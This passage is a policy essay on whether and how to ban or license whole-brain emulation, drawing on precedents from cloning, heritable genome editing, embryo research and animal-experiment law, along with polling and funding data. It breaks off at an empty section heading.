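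A frozen emulation, which cannot form new memories, might still feel pain. People with profound amnesia cannot form new lasting memories either, but they suffer like anyone else. A ban that applied only to emulations with plasticity would therefore reduce the danger of cheap labor and concentrated power but leave frozen copies unprotected. A ban that applied only above a minimum level of accuracy would have the same problem in a worse form, because it would permit the least accurate emulations of a person, which are the most likely to be confused or distressed.

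Metzinger's phrase "directly aims at" makes a ban depend on the purpose of the work. This lets a regulator exempt medical research even when its methods are identical to those of banned research, but a company can easily change its stated purpose. A purpose test works better for sales than for research, because a contract to rent out an emulation as an accountant is good evidence of how the owner intends to use it, whereas two laboratories studying how neurons learn may do the same experiments for very different reasons.

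### One clause, four models

A clause invented for illustration shows how these difficulties combine: "No person shall run a simulation of a whole human brain." Most people would probably think they knew what it prohibited.

| Model | Would the clause apply? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 fruit fly model | No, because a fly is not human | Reasonable for this model, which gives little sign of experience |
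| A future mouse emulation | No, because a mouse is not human | Allows experiments that might cause serious suffering |
| A model of part of the human cortex | No, because it is not a whole brain | Allows the partial emulations that AI developers might exploit |
| A statistical "digital twin" of the human brain | Probably | Stops medical research that copies no neurons |

A ban on "simulation" would apply most awkwardly to the digital twin that Stanford plans to train on brain imaging. Researchers in the field call such a model a simulation, even though it will contain no copy of anyone's neurons. The owner of a real human emulation could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the program is an emulation, not a simulation. A judge would probably reject this argument and use the ordinary meaning of the word, but a careful drafter would settle the question in the text of the ban.

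The word "whole" creates a larger loophole. If courts followed the convention that a whole-brain model has at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons, a model of the entire human cortex would be legal because it would have less than 20 percent. Since the ban covers only those who "run" an emulation, it permits scanning, storing and selling brain data. That is convenient for neuroscience, but someone could store a complete human model and run it in any country without a similar law. "A human brain" may not cover an emulation like Bradley and Saad's Emma, whose settings are averages from thousands of people.

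A second invented clause works better: "No person shall run a program that reproduces, neuron by neuron, the wiring of a scanned vertebrate brain, or of any part that includes more than a tenth of its cortex." It would allow the fly model, because flies are invertebrates. It would prohibit the mouse emulation and a large model of human cortex, but allow work on pieces as small as those mapped so far. It would also allow the digital twin and the Fudan simulation, because neither copies wiring neuron by neuron.

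The clause would still prohibit an emulation of a larval zebrafish, which has only about 100,000 neurons and is one of the next animals researchers hope to emulate. Stopping that work would remove much of the early warning that animal emulations could provide. The limit of a tenth is arbitrary, and a developer could stay under it by copying 9 percent of a human cortex or dividing a larger piece among several programs. The clause also would not cover an AI company that learns how the cortex works and builds its own system without copying any wiring.

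Exceptions for approved experiments would solve the zebrafish problem, but someone would have to decide which experiments to approve, and that would turn the ban into a licensing system.

### Cloning

A scientific advance has already overtaken a legal definition in Britain. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Six years later, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep without fertilization, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The Act did forbid cloning by replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but Dolly's makers had replaced the nucleus of an egg.

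In November 2001 an anti-abortion group that wanted to expose the gap persuaded the High Court that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act less than three weeks later. The new Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Higher courts then decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos after all, so both laws applied.

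The 2001 Act is a useful model because it prohibits only the last step of reproductive cloning, placing the embryo in a womb. British scientists could still create cloned embryos for research under license, so the ban did not need to define legitimate research. An equivalent ban on emulation would permit scanning and modeling but forbid anyone to start the finished program. But placing an embryo in a womb is a single, deliberate physical act, whereas an emulation team would run parts of its model thousands of times during development. The last of these tests might differ from the forbidden act only in how many parts were running.

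Parliament later replaced the 2001 Act with a broader rule. Since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, a clinic may place an embryo in a woman only if it is a "permitted embryo", which the Act defines as one created by fertilization and with unaltered DNA, though regulations may allow treatment of mitochondrial disease. This rule covers cloning and genetic modification without describing every technique that might achieve them. A similar rule for emulation would list the brain models that people may run and forbid all others. It would be harder to evade than a list of prohibited models, but also much more burdensome, because there are only a few lawful ways to make a baby and an enormous number of legitimate computer models of the brain.

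Dozens of other countries have banned reproductive cloning. An international agreement was harder to reach, although almost no government wanted cloned babies. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations convention against reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also prohibit cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and several other countries allowed. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration that is not legally binding, with 84 countries voting for it, 34 voting against and 37 abstaining. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

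The same disagreement prevented a federal ban in the United States. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 (265 to 162) and 2003 (241 to 155), but the Senate, divided over research cloning, passed neither. More than a dozen states have their own bans. California adopted a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002, before the moratorium expired. The Food and Drug Administration also claims authority over any attempt to clone a person, though no court has tested that claim.

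Advocates of an emulation ban could easily repeat this mistake. Many governments might agree to forbid unlicensed copies of living or dead people, but far fewer would agree if the same text also restricted brain mapping or experiments on learning. Advocates who propose the wider ban could therefore fail to get even the narrower one.

Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never provided genetic proof. The law may have discouraged more serious attempts, but biology was probably a greater obstacle. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method. Using cells from a fetus, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy monkeys. Using cells from adults, they put 181 embryos into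 42 surrogates, and the only two monkeys born soon died. At similar success rates, a doctor trying to clone a person would need dozens of women, most of whom would lose their pregnancies or never become pregnant.

People also have little reason to clone a human. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilization or donated eggs and sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a new baby without the child's memories. For comparison, pet cloning is legal in the United States and works well enough to sell, and some owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for a copy of a dog.

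### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that future generations can inherit. It is a harder test of a ban than cloning is, because CRISPR, an editing technique introduced in 2012, soon made it possible for a small team with access to a fertility clinic.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, to make the girls resistant to the virus. A third child was born the following year. The fathers had HIV, but the medical justification was poor because clinics already knew how to prevent transmission during fertility treatment. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost unanimously.

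Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited clinics from using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but set no specific criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore relied on the general offense of practicing medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. According to the official account, the group had forged ethical review documents. Since China changed its criminal code in 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

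The sentence shows that a government can punish a violation under a general law if it wants to, but it came too late to prevent three births. A prosecutor who tried the same approach against an unauthorized emulation would have a weaker legal basis, because running software on a dead person's brain data isn't medical practice.

When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The United States has an unusual barrier. Since late 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing any application to create a modified embryo for pregnancy, and a trial cannot lawfully begin without that review. The restriction is in annual spending legislation, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

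In March 2019, after He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included Eric Lander, the first author, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped to develop CRISPR. They proposed that countries voluntarily prohibit clinical use for an initial period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that, any country could approve a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, examined the case openly and had broad support from its own society. These conditions are more precise than Metzinger's, and they let governments reach different conclusions.

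Governments did not adopt the plan as a formal agreement. If the five-year moratorium proposed in 2019 had taken effect then, it would have ended before May 2025, when the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, an American scientific society and an industry alliance called for a ten-year moratorium. Several startups were seeking investment for embryo editing at the time, which suggests that scientific disapproval had not eliminated commercial interest.

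Bublitz and colleagues cite the prohibition on germline editing as one that gained wide acceptance and guided the development of a technology, while acknowledging that other moratoria failed or unnecessarily obstructed innovation. Their description is fair if a ban is meant to secure general restraint. Thousands of laboratories can edit human cells, but only one team is known to have used the technique to produce children by 2019. That one case makes the description too generous if a ban is meant to prevent every use.

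### Law, difficulty and demand

Human reproductive cloning has probably remained rare more for technical reasons than legal ones. The United States has no federal law specifically banning it, and some states don't ban it either, yet there has been no confirmed human clone there. Bans still matter because they make it riskier for clinics to experiment, and they would matter more if primate cloning became reliable.

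Law and professional disapproval explain more of the restraint in embryo editing than in cloning, because the editing technique was available and clearly less difficult. The prohibition still failed at least once, when He Jiankui showed that a determined scientist could use the technique. Low demand also contributed, because couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Nobody can separate these influences exactly.

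Human emulation is currently far more difficult than cloning or editing a child. If a country banned it in 2027, the country could report perfect compliance for decades without the law having prevented anything. The ban would be tested only once emulation worked. Demand might then be much stronger than it has ever been for edited babies, which offer parents a limited medical benefit at best, or for cloned ones, which offer investors almost nothing. Someone who is dying may see emulation as a chance to survive, and an employer may see it as a source of cheap skilled labor.

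Professional disapproval would also be weaker than it was for embryo editing. He Jiankui worked secretly because he knew most of his colleagues would object. Eon Systems openly advertises its plan to emulate a human brain, and many leading researchers in the field hope someone will succeed. A ban could change those attitudes over time, but it would begin without the broad scientific agreement that supported the prohibition on embryo editing.

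A single violation could also do much more damage. He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, and each further child would have required another pregnancy. Someone who succeeded in emulating a brain once could copy the result as often as the available computers allowed. The high cost of early emulations would at first limit both the number of copies and the number of groups able to violate the ban, but these limits would weaken as computing got cheaper.

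These precedents modestly support an early, narrow ban on running human emulations. Such a ban would require little sacrifice while nobody can make an emulation, and it might establish a norm before companies have money at stake. The precedents are weaker evidence that a ban would hold after the technology became practical and profitable.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A ban on sentient AI would probably be popular in the United States. In the 2021 round of Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, about 58 percent of respondents agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in ...". Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had predicted a median of 24 percent.

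Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that support for a ban on sentient AI rose to 62 percent in the main 2023 survey and to 66 percent in late 2024. The 2024 figure comes from 1,099 adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. That figure excludes people who answered "no opinion", so the share of all adults who favor a ban is somewhat lower.

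Support also varied with who was surveyed. When the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, only 57 percent supported the ban. These respondents had more education and more experience with AI than the other sample, were less religious and tended to be more liberal. The measured differences explained little of the gap in general attitudes between the groups, so the researchers could not just adjust one sample to match the other.

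The surrounding questions may also affect people's answers. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes an additional survey from May to July 2023, also of 1,099 adults, that emphasized AI's risks, while the main survey emphasized the moral treatment of AI. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 70 percent of respondents to the additional survey supported the ban on sentience, eight points more than in the main survey that year. In the additional survey, 71 percent supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72 percent supported a ban on "robot-human hybrids".

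The survey result most relevant to emulation is that 59 percent opposed uploading human minds to computers. This is weaker evidence of support for a ban than the other figures, because people can oppose a technology without wanting to make it illegal. Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI might also not extend it to emulation, since they may be imagining a robot with alien feelings rather than a copy of a person.

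Many respondents were also unsure what they were being asked to prohibit. In the nationally representative 2024 sample, 17 percent thought sentient robots or AIs already existed, and another 38 percent were not sure. When asked whether such machines were possible, 25 percent thought they were not, so they would see nothing to lose in agreeing to a ban.

Fernandez and colleagues doubt that people who express concern for AI would make real sacrifices to protect it. They point out that many people are troubled by the treatment of farm animals but still buy meat, and that an earlier Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate. It is easy to support a ban on emulation while nobody can be emulated, and people's answers could change considerably if their own dying parent asked for it.

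## How would licensing work?

Licensing, like a ban, prohibits an activity by default, but the regulator expects to approve applications fairly often, attaches conditions to each license and can revoke it if the holder breaks them. Britain has run two systems of this kind for decades, one for research on human embryos and one for experiments on live animals. People dispute the moral status of embryos and animals, as they do that of emulations, so these systems are better models for emulation than licenses for pharmacies or explosives.

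### Embryos and the 14-day limit

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, researchers need a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to work on human embryos. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, describes the requirements. Applicants must show a specific purpose, a clear end point and auditable records. The work must serve at least one of eight purposes listed in law, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Donors consent to a named project rather than to research in general. Scientists who want to create embryos, instead of using ones left over from fertility treatment, must show an exceptional need. Nobody may place a research embryo in a womb.

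HFEA inspectors visit laboratories and examine their records, and the HFEA can suspend or revoke a license. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* describes complaints in June 2026 that inspection standards were inconsistent and the HFEA's powers were weak. The HFEA can do little to stop clinics from selling unproven extras because the Act contains no explicit principle of patient protection. An emulation regulator would have similar trouble protecting emulations if its statute did not mention their welfare.

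The best-known condition is that researchers must stop growing an embryo 14 days after fertilization, or sooner if it develops the primitive streak, a groove that marks the start of the body plan. Anyone who continues can go to prison for up to ten years. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in a 1984 report. Biology was one reason for choosing roughly that stage, since a younger embryo can still split into twins and has no nerve cells. But people disagreed deeply about when an embryo begins to matter, and a limit in days let them set a rule without settling that question. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

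For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long. Then in 2016 researchers grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. In November 2024 the HFEA itself recommended extending the limit to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* says this would help research on miscarriage and genetic conditions. The HFEA had considered the argument that scientists should first learn more from the 14 days they already have, but decided the case for extension was stronger.

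Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing it, with a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November to let scientists create embryos for research, but kept the same limit. A numerical limit on emulation might have a similar history. Legislators could easily agree on it while nobody could reach it, but would face pressure from researchers once somebody could.

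Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and the Act does not cover them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics advises against regulating these models as embryos, and points out that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It recommends a separate legal category with a few firm prohibitions and a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator tries out rules on supervised projects. Emulated animals would likewise resemble live ones enough to raise some of the same concerns, but differ enough to need their own rules.

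### Animals: the person, the project and the place

A painful experiment on a live mouse in Britain requires three licenses from the Home Office, the interior ministry. A personal license certifies that the experimenter has the training for particular procedures. A project license approves a program of work for up to five years. An establishment license covers the place, which must have suitable housing, a vet and named staff responsible for the animals' care. These requirements apply to any procedure that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as skillfully inserting a hypodermic needle.

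The project license involves the hardest judgment. Applicants must explain why they cannot replace the animals with another method, why they cannot use fewer, and how they will refine the procedures to reduce suffering. They also predict whether each procedure will be mild, moderate, severe, or done under an anesthetic from which the animal never wakes. The laboratory's ethical review body comments first, and then Home Office inspectors assess whether the likely benefit justifies the harm. They have no formula for this, so they might approve a severe study of a fatal disease but reject a mild study of a trivial question. The Home Office will not license some experiments, including any on great apes, whatever the benefit.

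After the experiment, the laboratory reports how much each animal suffered. Inspectors can compare this with the prediction, and if they find an animal suffering excessively, they can order the laboratory to kill it. They could order a laboratory to pause an emulation instead.

### A scheme for emulation

This scheme is invented, not a published proposal. It borrows three types of license from animal research. A personal license would cover anyone able to start, stop or edit an emulation, a project license would cover the purpose and the number of runs, and a facility license would cover the computers. The level of scrutiny would depend on the species and how much of the brain the model reproduced.

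| Category | Models covered | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Models that do not copy an animal's wiring neuron by neuron | Nothing |
| Registered | Invertebrate brains; vertebrate models with no more than a tenth of the brain's neurons or of its cortex | Notice to the regulator and a log of every run |
| Animal license | Larger models of vertebrate brains | The three permissions and a weighing of harm against benefit |
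| Human license | Larger models of human brains, whether from one person or several | The same, plus valid consent and a public decision |
| Closed | Human emulations for hire, sale or military use | No license available |

Registration would keep the regulator informed about work on fly and worm emulations without delaying it. One weakness is that a model of 9 percent of a human cortex would also need only registration, but the regulator could place such doubtful cases in a sandbox like the one suggested for embryo models.

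Some of the license conditions come from published work, though that work does not propose licenses. For animals, the default comes from Sandberg's principle of analogy, which treats an emulated animal like a live one. An emulated mouse would therefore get a painkiller in most painful procedures, as a live mouse would.

In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) ask organizations that might build a conscious AI, deliberately or by accident, to make voluntary public commitments. Developers would run fewer copies for less total time, increase the systems' abilities gradually and let independent experts audit their assessments of consciousness. A developer that came to believe it had made a conscious system by accident would generally pause the work. Developers would withhold the full technical details of any system they believed to be conscious, to prevent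 people who might mistreat it from reproducing it.

Carboncopies, a nonprofit foundation that promotes brain emulation, is writing an *Ethics Framework* for the field. The *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access and safety. It also calls for oversight mechanisms to be in place before they are needed, which supports creating a regulator early. The foundation was still developing the framework in December 2025, and its summary lists aims but no conditions precise enough for an inspector to check.

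For human scans, the scheme would require written, witnessed consent to a named project, which is stricter than the rule for embryo donors. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) would also bar project staff and their relatives from volunteering, because they might feel pressure to agree. The idea comes from the Human Genome Project, which did not accept DNA from its own laboratories' staff. Feygin and colleagues would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65, and give candidates a long training period in which to change their minds. The upper age limit is poorly suited to destructive scanning after death, since a dying 80-year-old has much less to lose than a healthy 40-year-old.

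Feygin and colleagues also ask whether a volunteer could withdraw once the emulation was running as a separate individual. After a destructive scan, the volunteer is no longer there to withdraw, so the scheme would give the emulation the right to do so. If it refused to continue, the operator would have to pause it and report the refusal to the regulator.

A cap on total simulated time would be the counterpart of the 14-day limit. It would turn Butlin and Lappas's advice to run fewer copies for less time into a rule that an inspector could check, since an inspector can measure how long an emulation has run but not what it feels. Ten copies that each ran for six simulated hours would use 60 hours of the allowance, however fast the computer was. The facility would record every start, pause, edit and copy in a log that its operators could not alter.

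British law requires researchers to destroy their embryos at the end of a project. The emulation scheme would instead require developers to store their emulations, because deletion might amount to killing and cannot be reversed. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing the technology. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 synapses and each synapse takes ten bytes to store (both invented round figures). A mouse emulation would then take up 3.5 terabytes and a human emulation 4,300. A laboratory could keep dozens of mouse emulations on a few thousand dollars' worth of disks, but storing each human copy might cost around $100,000, which would give developers a reason to make fewer of them.

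Saved copies could also attract thieves. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. Licensed facilities would therefore keep emulations off the internet and encrypt the stored ones, with the regulator holding one of the two keys needed to open them. The storage rule would have an exception for an emulated person who was suffering and asked the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. Linssen and Koene compare this to euthanasia, and the regulator would need a similarly careful procedure.

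### Testing fidelity

If a license depends on how closely a model reproduces a brain, regulators need a way to measure this, but the most informative tests involve running the model. To find out whether an emulation required a license, a developer would have to run it, and it might suffer. The scheme avoids this by classifying models according to their inputs, mainly the species and how much of the brain is modeled, which an inspector can check beforehand. Functional tests would follow during a short first run under license.

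Linssen and Koene describe two groups of tests. One compares the activity of the simulated network with a real brain's, including how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is correlated and how they respond to stimuli. The other uses standard psychological tests of abilities such as navigating a maze or remembering a sequence of letters, along with questions about personal memories. An emulation passes if it matches the original, so the emulation of a dyslexic volunteer should also be dyslexic.

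These tests can reveal faults that inspecting the model would miss. A computer runs a simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the simulated neurons begin to fire artificially in sync. Halving the step length typically doubles the computation, so developers have a reason to keep the steps long. Testers can run the same model with different step lengths and see whether the results change.

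Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", and nobody has settled what score an emulation would need to pass. Some processes inside cells may have effects that behavioral tests can hardly detect. A person who wakes up in a computer might also change in personality and goals because of the experience, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the procedure. An emulated mouse cannot answer questions, so testers would have to rely on its behavior and on recordings of live mice, which cover only a small share of their neurons.

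Even if an emulation behaved exactly like the original animal, that would not show what it experiences. Suppose an emulated mouse flinches when pinched, licks its paw and avoids the place where it was pinched, as the live mouse did. People who think the right computation is enough for experience will conclude that it feels pain, while those who think experience requires living tissue would expect the same behavior from software that feels nothing. Since both groups expect this result, neither has a reason to change its mind. A poor match is also ambiguous, because the emulation may be too crude to feel anything or may be in constant distress.

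A cautious regulator would therefore use the tests only to add protection. A close match could move a model into a stricter category, but a poor match could not move it into a looser one, so developers would gain less by building models to fail the tests. This rule is stricter than Sandberg's standard for setting aside the principle of analogy.

### A mouse in a pain study

Suppose that someone has built a working mouse emulation, and a British laboratory wants to use it to test a drug for nerve pain. The usual experiment would injure a nerve in each of 60 live mice and observe them for 14 days, a total of 840 mouse-days. The laboratory proposes to run 200 copies of one emulated mouse for 14 simulated days each. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

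The model reproduces a whole vertebrate brain, so it needs an animal license. The laboratory argues that its study would spare live mice, and government policy supports that aim. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Mini lab-grown human organs to boost search for new treatments* describes a £75 million strategy for replacing animals in research. The strategy has already supported software that predicts how drugs move through the body.

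Under the principle of analogy, however, the inspector also has to count the emulated mice. Running 200 copies for 14 days makes 2,800 mouse-days, more than three times the 840 in the live experiment. If the emulation either feels pain as a mouse does or feels nothing, the proposal causes less expected suffering than the live experiment only if the chance that it feels pain is below 30 percent (840 divided by 2,800).

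The plan is also poor science, because two hundred copies of one mouse show how the drug affects that mouse but little about mice in general. The inspector asks for scans of six mice. Each emulation would receive one simulated injury, and its pain would develop over seven simulated days. The operator would then save its state and start six one-day runs from it, three with the drug and three without, to allow for random variation in the model.

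The injuries now account for 42 mouse-days and the runs for 36, so the total is 78, a reduction of 97 percent. Even if the emulations certainly felt pain, this would be less than a tenth of the total for the live experiment. The comparison holds only if the study replaces that experiment. If the laboratory plans to repeat the test on live mice anyway, the emulated suffering is added to that of the live mice.

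The inspector next asks whether the model is accurate enough for the study. Lasting nerve pain depends partly on changes in the spinal cord and on immune cells, which a brain emulation does not include. If the model is too crude to predict the drug's effect, the study has no benefit to justify any harm. But if it is accurate enough to replace a mouse in a pain study, the laboratory can hardly argue that it is too crude to feel pain. The laboratory could still argue that no software can feel anything, but that philosophical claim is disputed, and the inspector should not rely on it when the animals' welfare is at stake.

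The regulator would probably first approve a trial in which one emulated mouse ran for one simulated hour and received a mild pinch. Researchers would compare the results with recordings from live mice. If they matched well, the full study could go ahead, limited to 78 simulated days. The software would pause a run if activity in the pain pathways passed an agreed level, and each mouse would receive an effective simulated painkiller when its run ended. The laboratory would store the 36 final states in about 126 terabytes and could not restart them without a new license.

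### Objections and replies

Critics could call this weighing of harm a pretense, because there is no accepted measure of an emulation's welfare. Animal inspectors also lack a direct measure, so they infer suffering from signs such as posture and weight loss and sort it into broad bands. An emulation would be easier to assess in that its operator could record everything that happened inside it. But inspectors trust the signs in a live mouse because mice and humans have similar biological machinery for pain, and people dispute whether software can do the same job. The comparison with animal inspection is reasonable for a whole emulated mouse but much weaker for an isolated piece of cortex, which has no normal behavior to use as a baseline.

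The regulator might also come to serve the interests of the people it regulates. It would need expertise from a tiny field, many of whose members want emulation to succeed. The published standards come partly from interested parties, since Linssen and Koene belong to Carboncopies and Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a company that works on AI consciousness. The British record does not remove this concern. The Home Office refuses very few project applications outright, although applicants often revise or withdraw them before a decision.

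The best protection is to limit what the regulator can decide. The HFEA can argue for a longer limit on embryo research but cannot grant one. By law, its chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and such professionals must make up fewer than half of the other members. An emulation statute could copy these membership rules and let only Parliament license anything in the closed category.

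Others object that licensing would make a wrong practice respectable and that the limits would then loosen. Embryo research gives this some support. Britain expanded its list of permitted research purposes in 2001 and is now considering a longer time limit, while the Netherlands has moved from using leftover embryos to allowing new ones to be created for research. Butlin and Lappas, who reject Metzinger's moratorium, reply that companies may create conscious systems by accident while trying to build more capable ones, and that research could show how to avoid this. This reply is good for AI in general but weaker for emulation, because nobody would copy an entire mouse brain by accident. A better reply is that running an emulated mouse in pain is already legal without a licence, so a licensing law would restrict the practice more than current law does.

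The last objection is that developers will go abroad. An emulation company could move more easily than embryo researchers, who depend on fertility clinics and donors, because it could send its software to another country in an afternoon. Britain's experience is mildly reassuring, since embryo research has continued there for 36 years despite severe criminal penalties. The number of embryos donated each year fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions a shift toward stem cells as one suggested reason. In Australia, by contrast, the work stopped because the law put it in a category that did not suit it.

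Clear and proportionate rules would give laboratories less reason to leave Britain. The law could also forbid license holders from sending brain scans to countries without comparable rules, and forbid British companies from buying services from unlicensed emulations abroad. These measures would put pressure on developers that needed British scans or customers, provided the regulator could detect the unlicensed work, but would have little effect on other developers.

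## What can funders and scientists restrict without a law?

A research funder can refuse a grant at its next meeting, while a licensing law could take years to pass. Scientists can also decline to do certain work, or to collaborate with people who do it. None of these decisions makes the work illegal, so their effect depends on whether someone else will fund it or do it.

### A small field with few payers

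By a rough estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in such a small community, one person's arrival or departure can change the field's course. The usual funding figure comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which puts funding for emulation itself at "probably in the low tens of millions annually" without citing a source. Its forecast assumes that the field will spend $100 million over the next three years, or about $33 million a year.

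That would be $66,000 for each of 500 people, which barely covers a salary and leaves nothing for microscopes. Either the full-time workforce is much smaller than 500 or, more likely, many of these people are paid from grants for other kinds of neuroscience. For instance, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed $150 million over five years to BRAIN CONNECTS, a program to develop methods for mapping brains. Counting that program would nearly double the yearly total. The analysis also puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, less than the American BRAIN Initiative alone received in 2023, so its financial figures should be read with some caution.

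Governments, charities and companies all support work relevant to whole-brain emulation. According to Schons, BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete mouse map by 2033. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the project that mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Google develops tracing software and has worked with Harvard and the Janelia research campus on a zebrafish data set that has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

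Funders' influence should grow as projects get bigger. Schons estimates that a good emulation of a fly or a young fish would cost about $100 million, a first mouse about $1 billion and a first human tens of billions, though he thinks the larger figures could easily be ten times too low. Hundreds of rich people could pay for a fly emulation, but only governments and the largest companies could pay for a human one, so an agreement among a few of them might be enough to stop it. Funders would lose some of this influence if emulation costs fell as quickly as the cost of brain mapping has.

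Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. Congress let the BRAIN Initiative's budget fall from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025 because it did not replace money that was running out from a 2016 law. The cut probably slowed brain mapping more than any funder's restriction on emulation has.

### Two projects that ended

Henry Markram's two big brain-simulation projects have closed. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after its planned ten years, having spent about €600 million of the €1 billion originally announced. In 2014, critics objected to its science, management and cost. The next year, its board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram, and the project shifted toward shared data and software, which continue as a research service called EBRAINS. The project's ethics program published advice in 2018 on military and intelligence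 uses of brain research.

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It relied mainly on Swiss government money and closed at the end of 2024, and a nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and tools. Fear of what emulation might do seems to have played no part in ending either project.

Later funders may have held back more out of disappointment than fear. Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, ran a meeting on whole-brain emulation in 2023. The record of that meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), calls the Human Brain Project "credibility-damaging" and lists funding among the field's main obstacles. But this restraint would probably end with the first convincing success.

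### Half a billion dollars for Flourish

Private money is already changing how the field is funded. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) repeats a Wired report of 4 June that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos supplied about a fifth, and the other investors included Alphabet's fund GV, Lux Capital and Catalio. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* gives the same valuation but also relies on Wired, so it is not independent confirmation. If the sum is right, it equals about 15 years of emulation funding at $33 million a year.

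Flourish plans to find the basic algorithms of natural intelligence and transfer them to silicon, without copying any particular person's brain. Its founder, Thomas Reardon, has recruited more than 20 specialists for this work. According to RBC-Ukraine, they are studying cortical columns, the small circuits that repeat across the cortex, and the company is buying electron microscopes. Flourish allows seven to ten years to build a full counterpart of the human brain but wants to sell products much sooner. One project is a memory system, modeled on the hippocampus, that would let an AI keep learning while people use it.

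Opponents of partial emulation fear this use of brain research, and Flourish is attempting it with no emulation project to draw on. Astera Neuro, a nonprofit, reportedly has a similar aim and a comparable budget. If a public agency refused to fund experiments on how neurons learn, it would not directly slow either organization, and some good researchers might apply to work at them instead.

The agency would keep some indirect influence, because companies hire scientists trained with public grants and use publicly funded data. RBC-Ukraine reports a finding that the fruit fly's neural network is ten times as efficient as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Whether or not that comparison is sound, public money helped pay for the fly's connectome, and anyone can download it. An agency could require applications for access to future data sets, but this would also inconvenience every university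 laboratory that wanted to use them.

### Four decisions about one mouse

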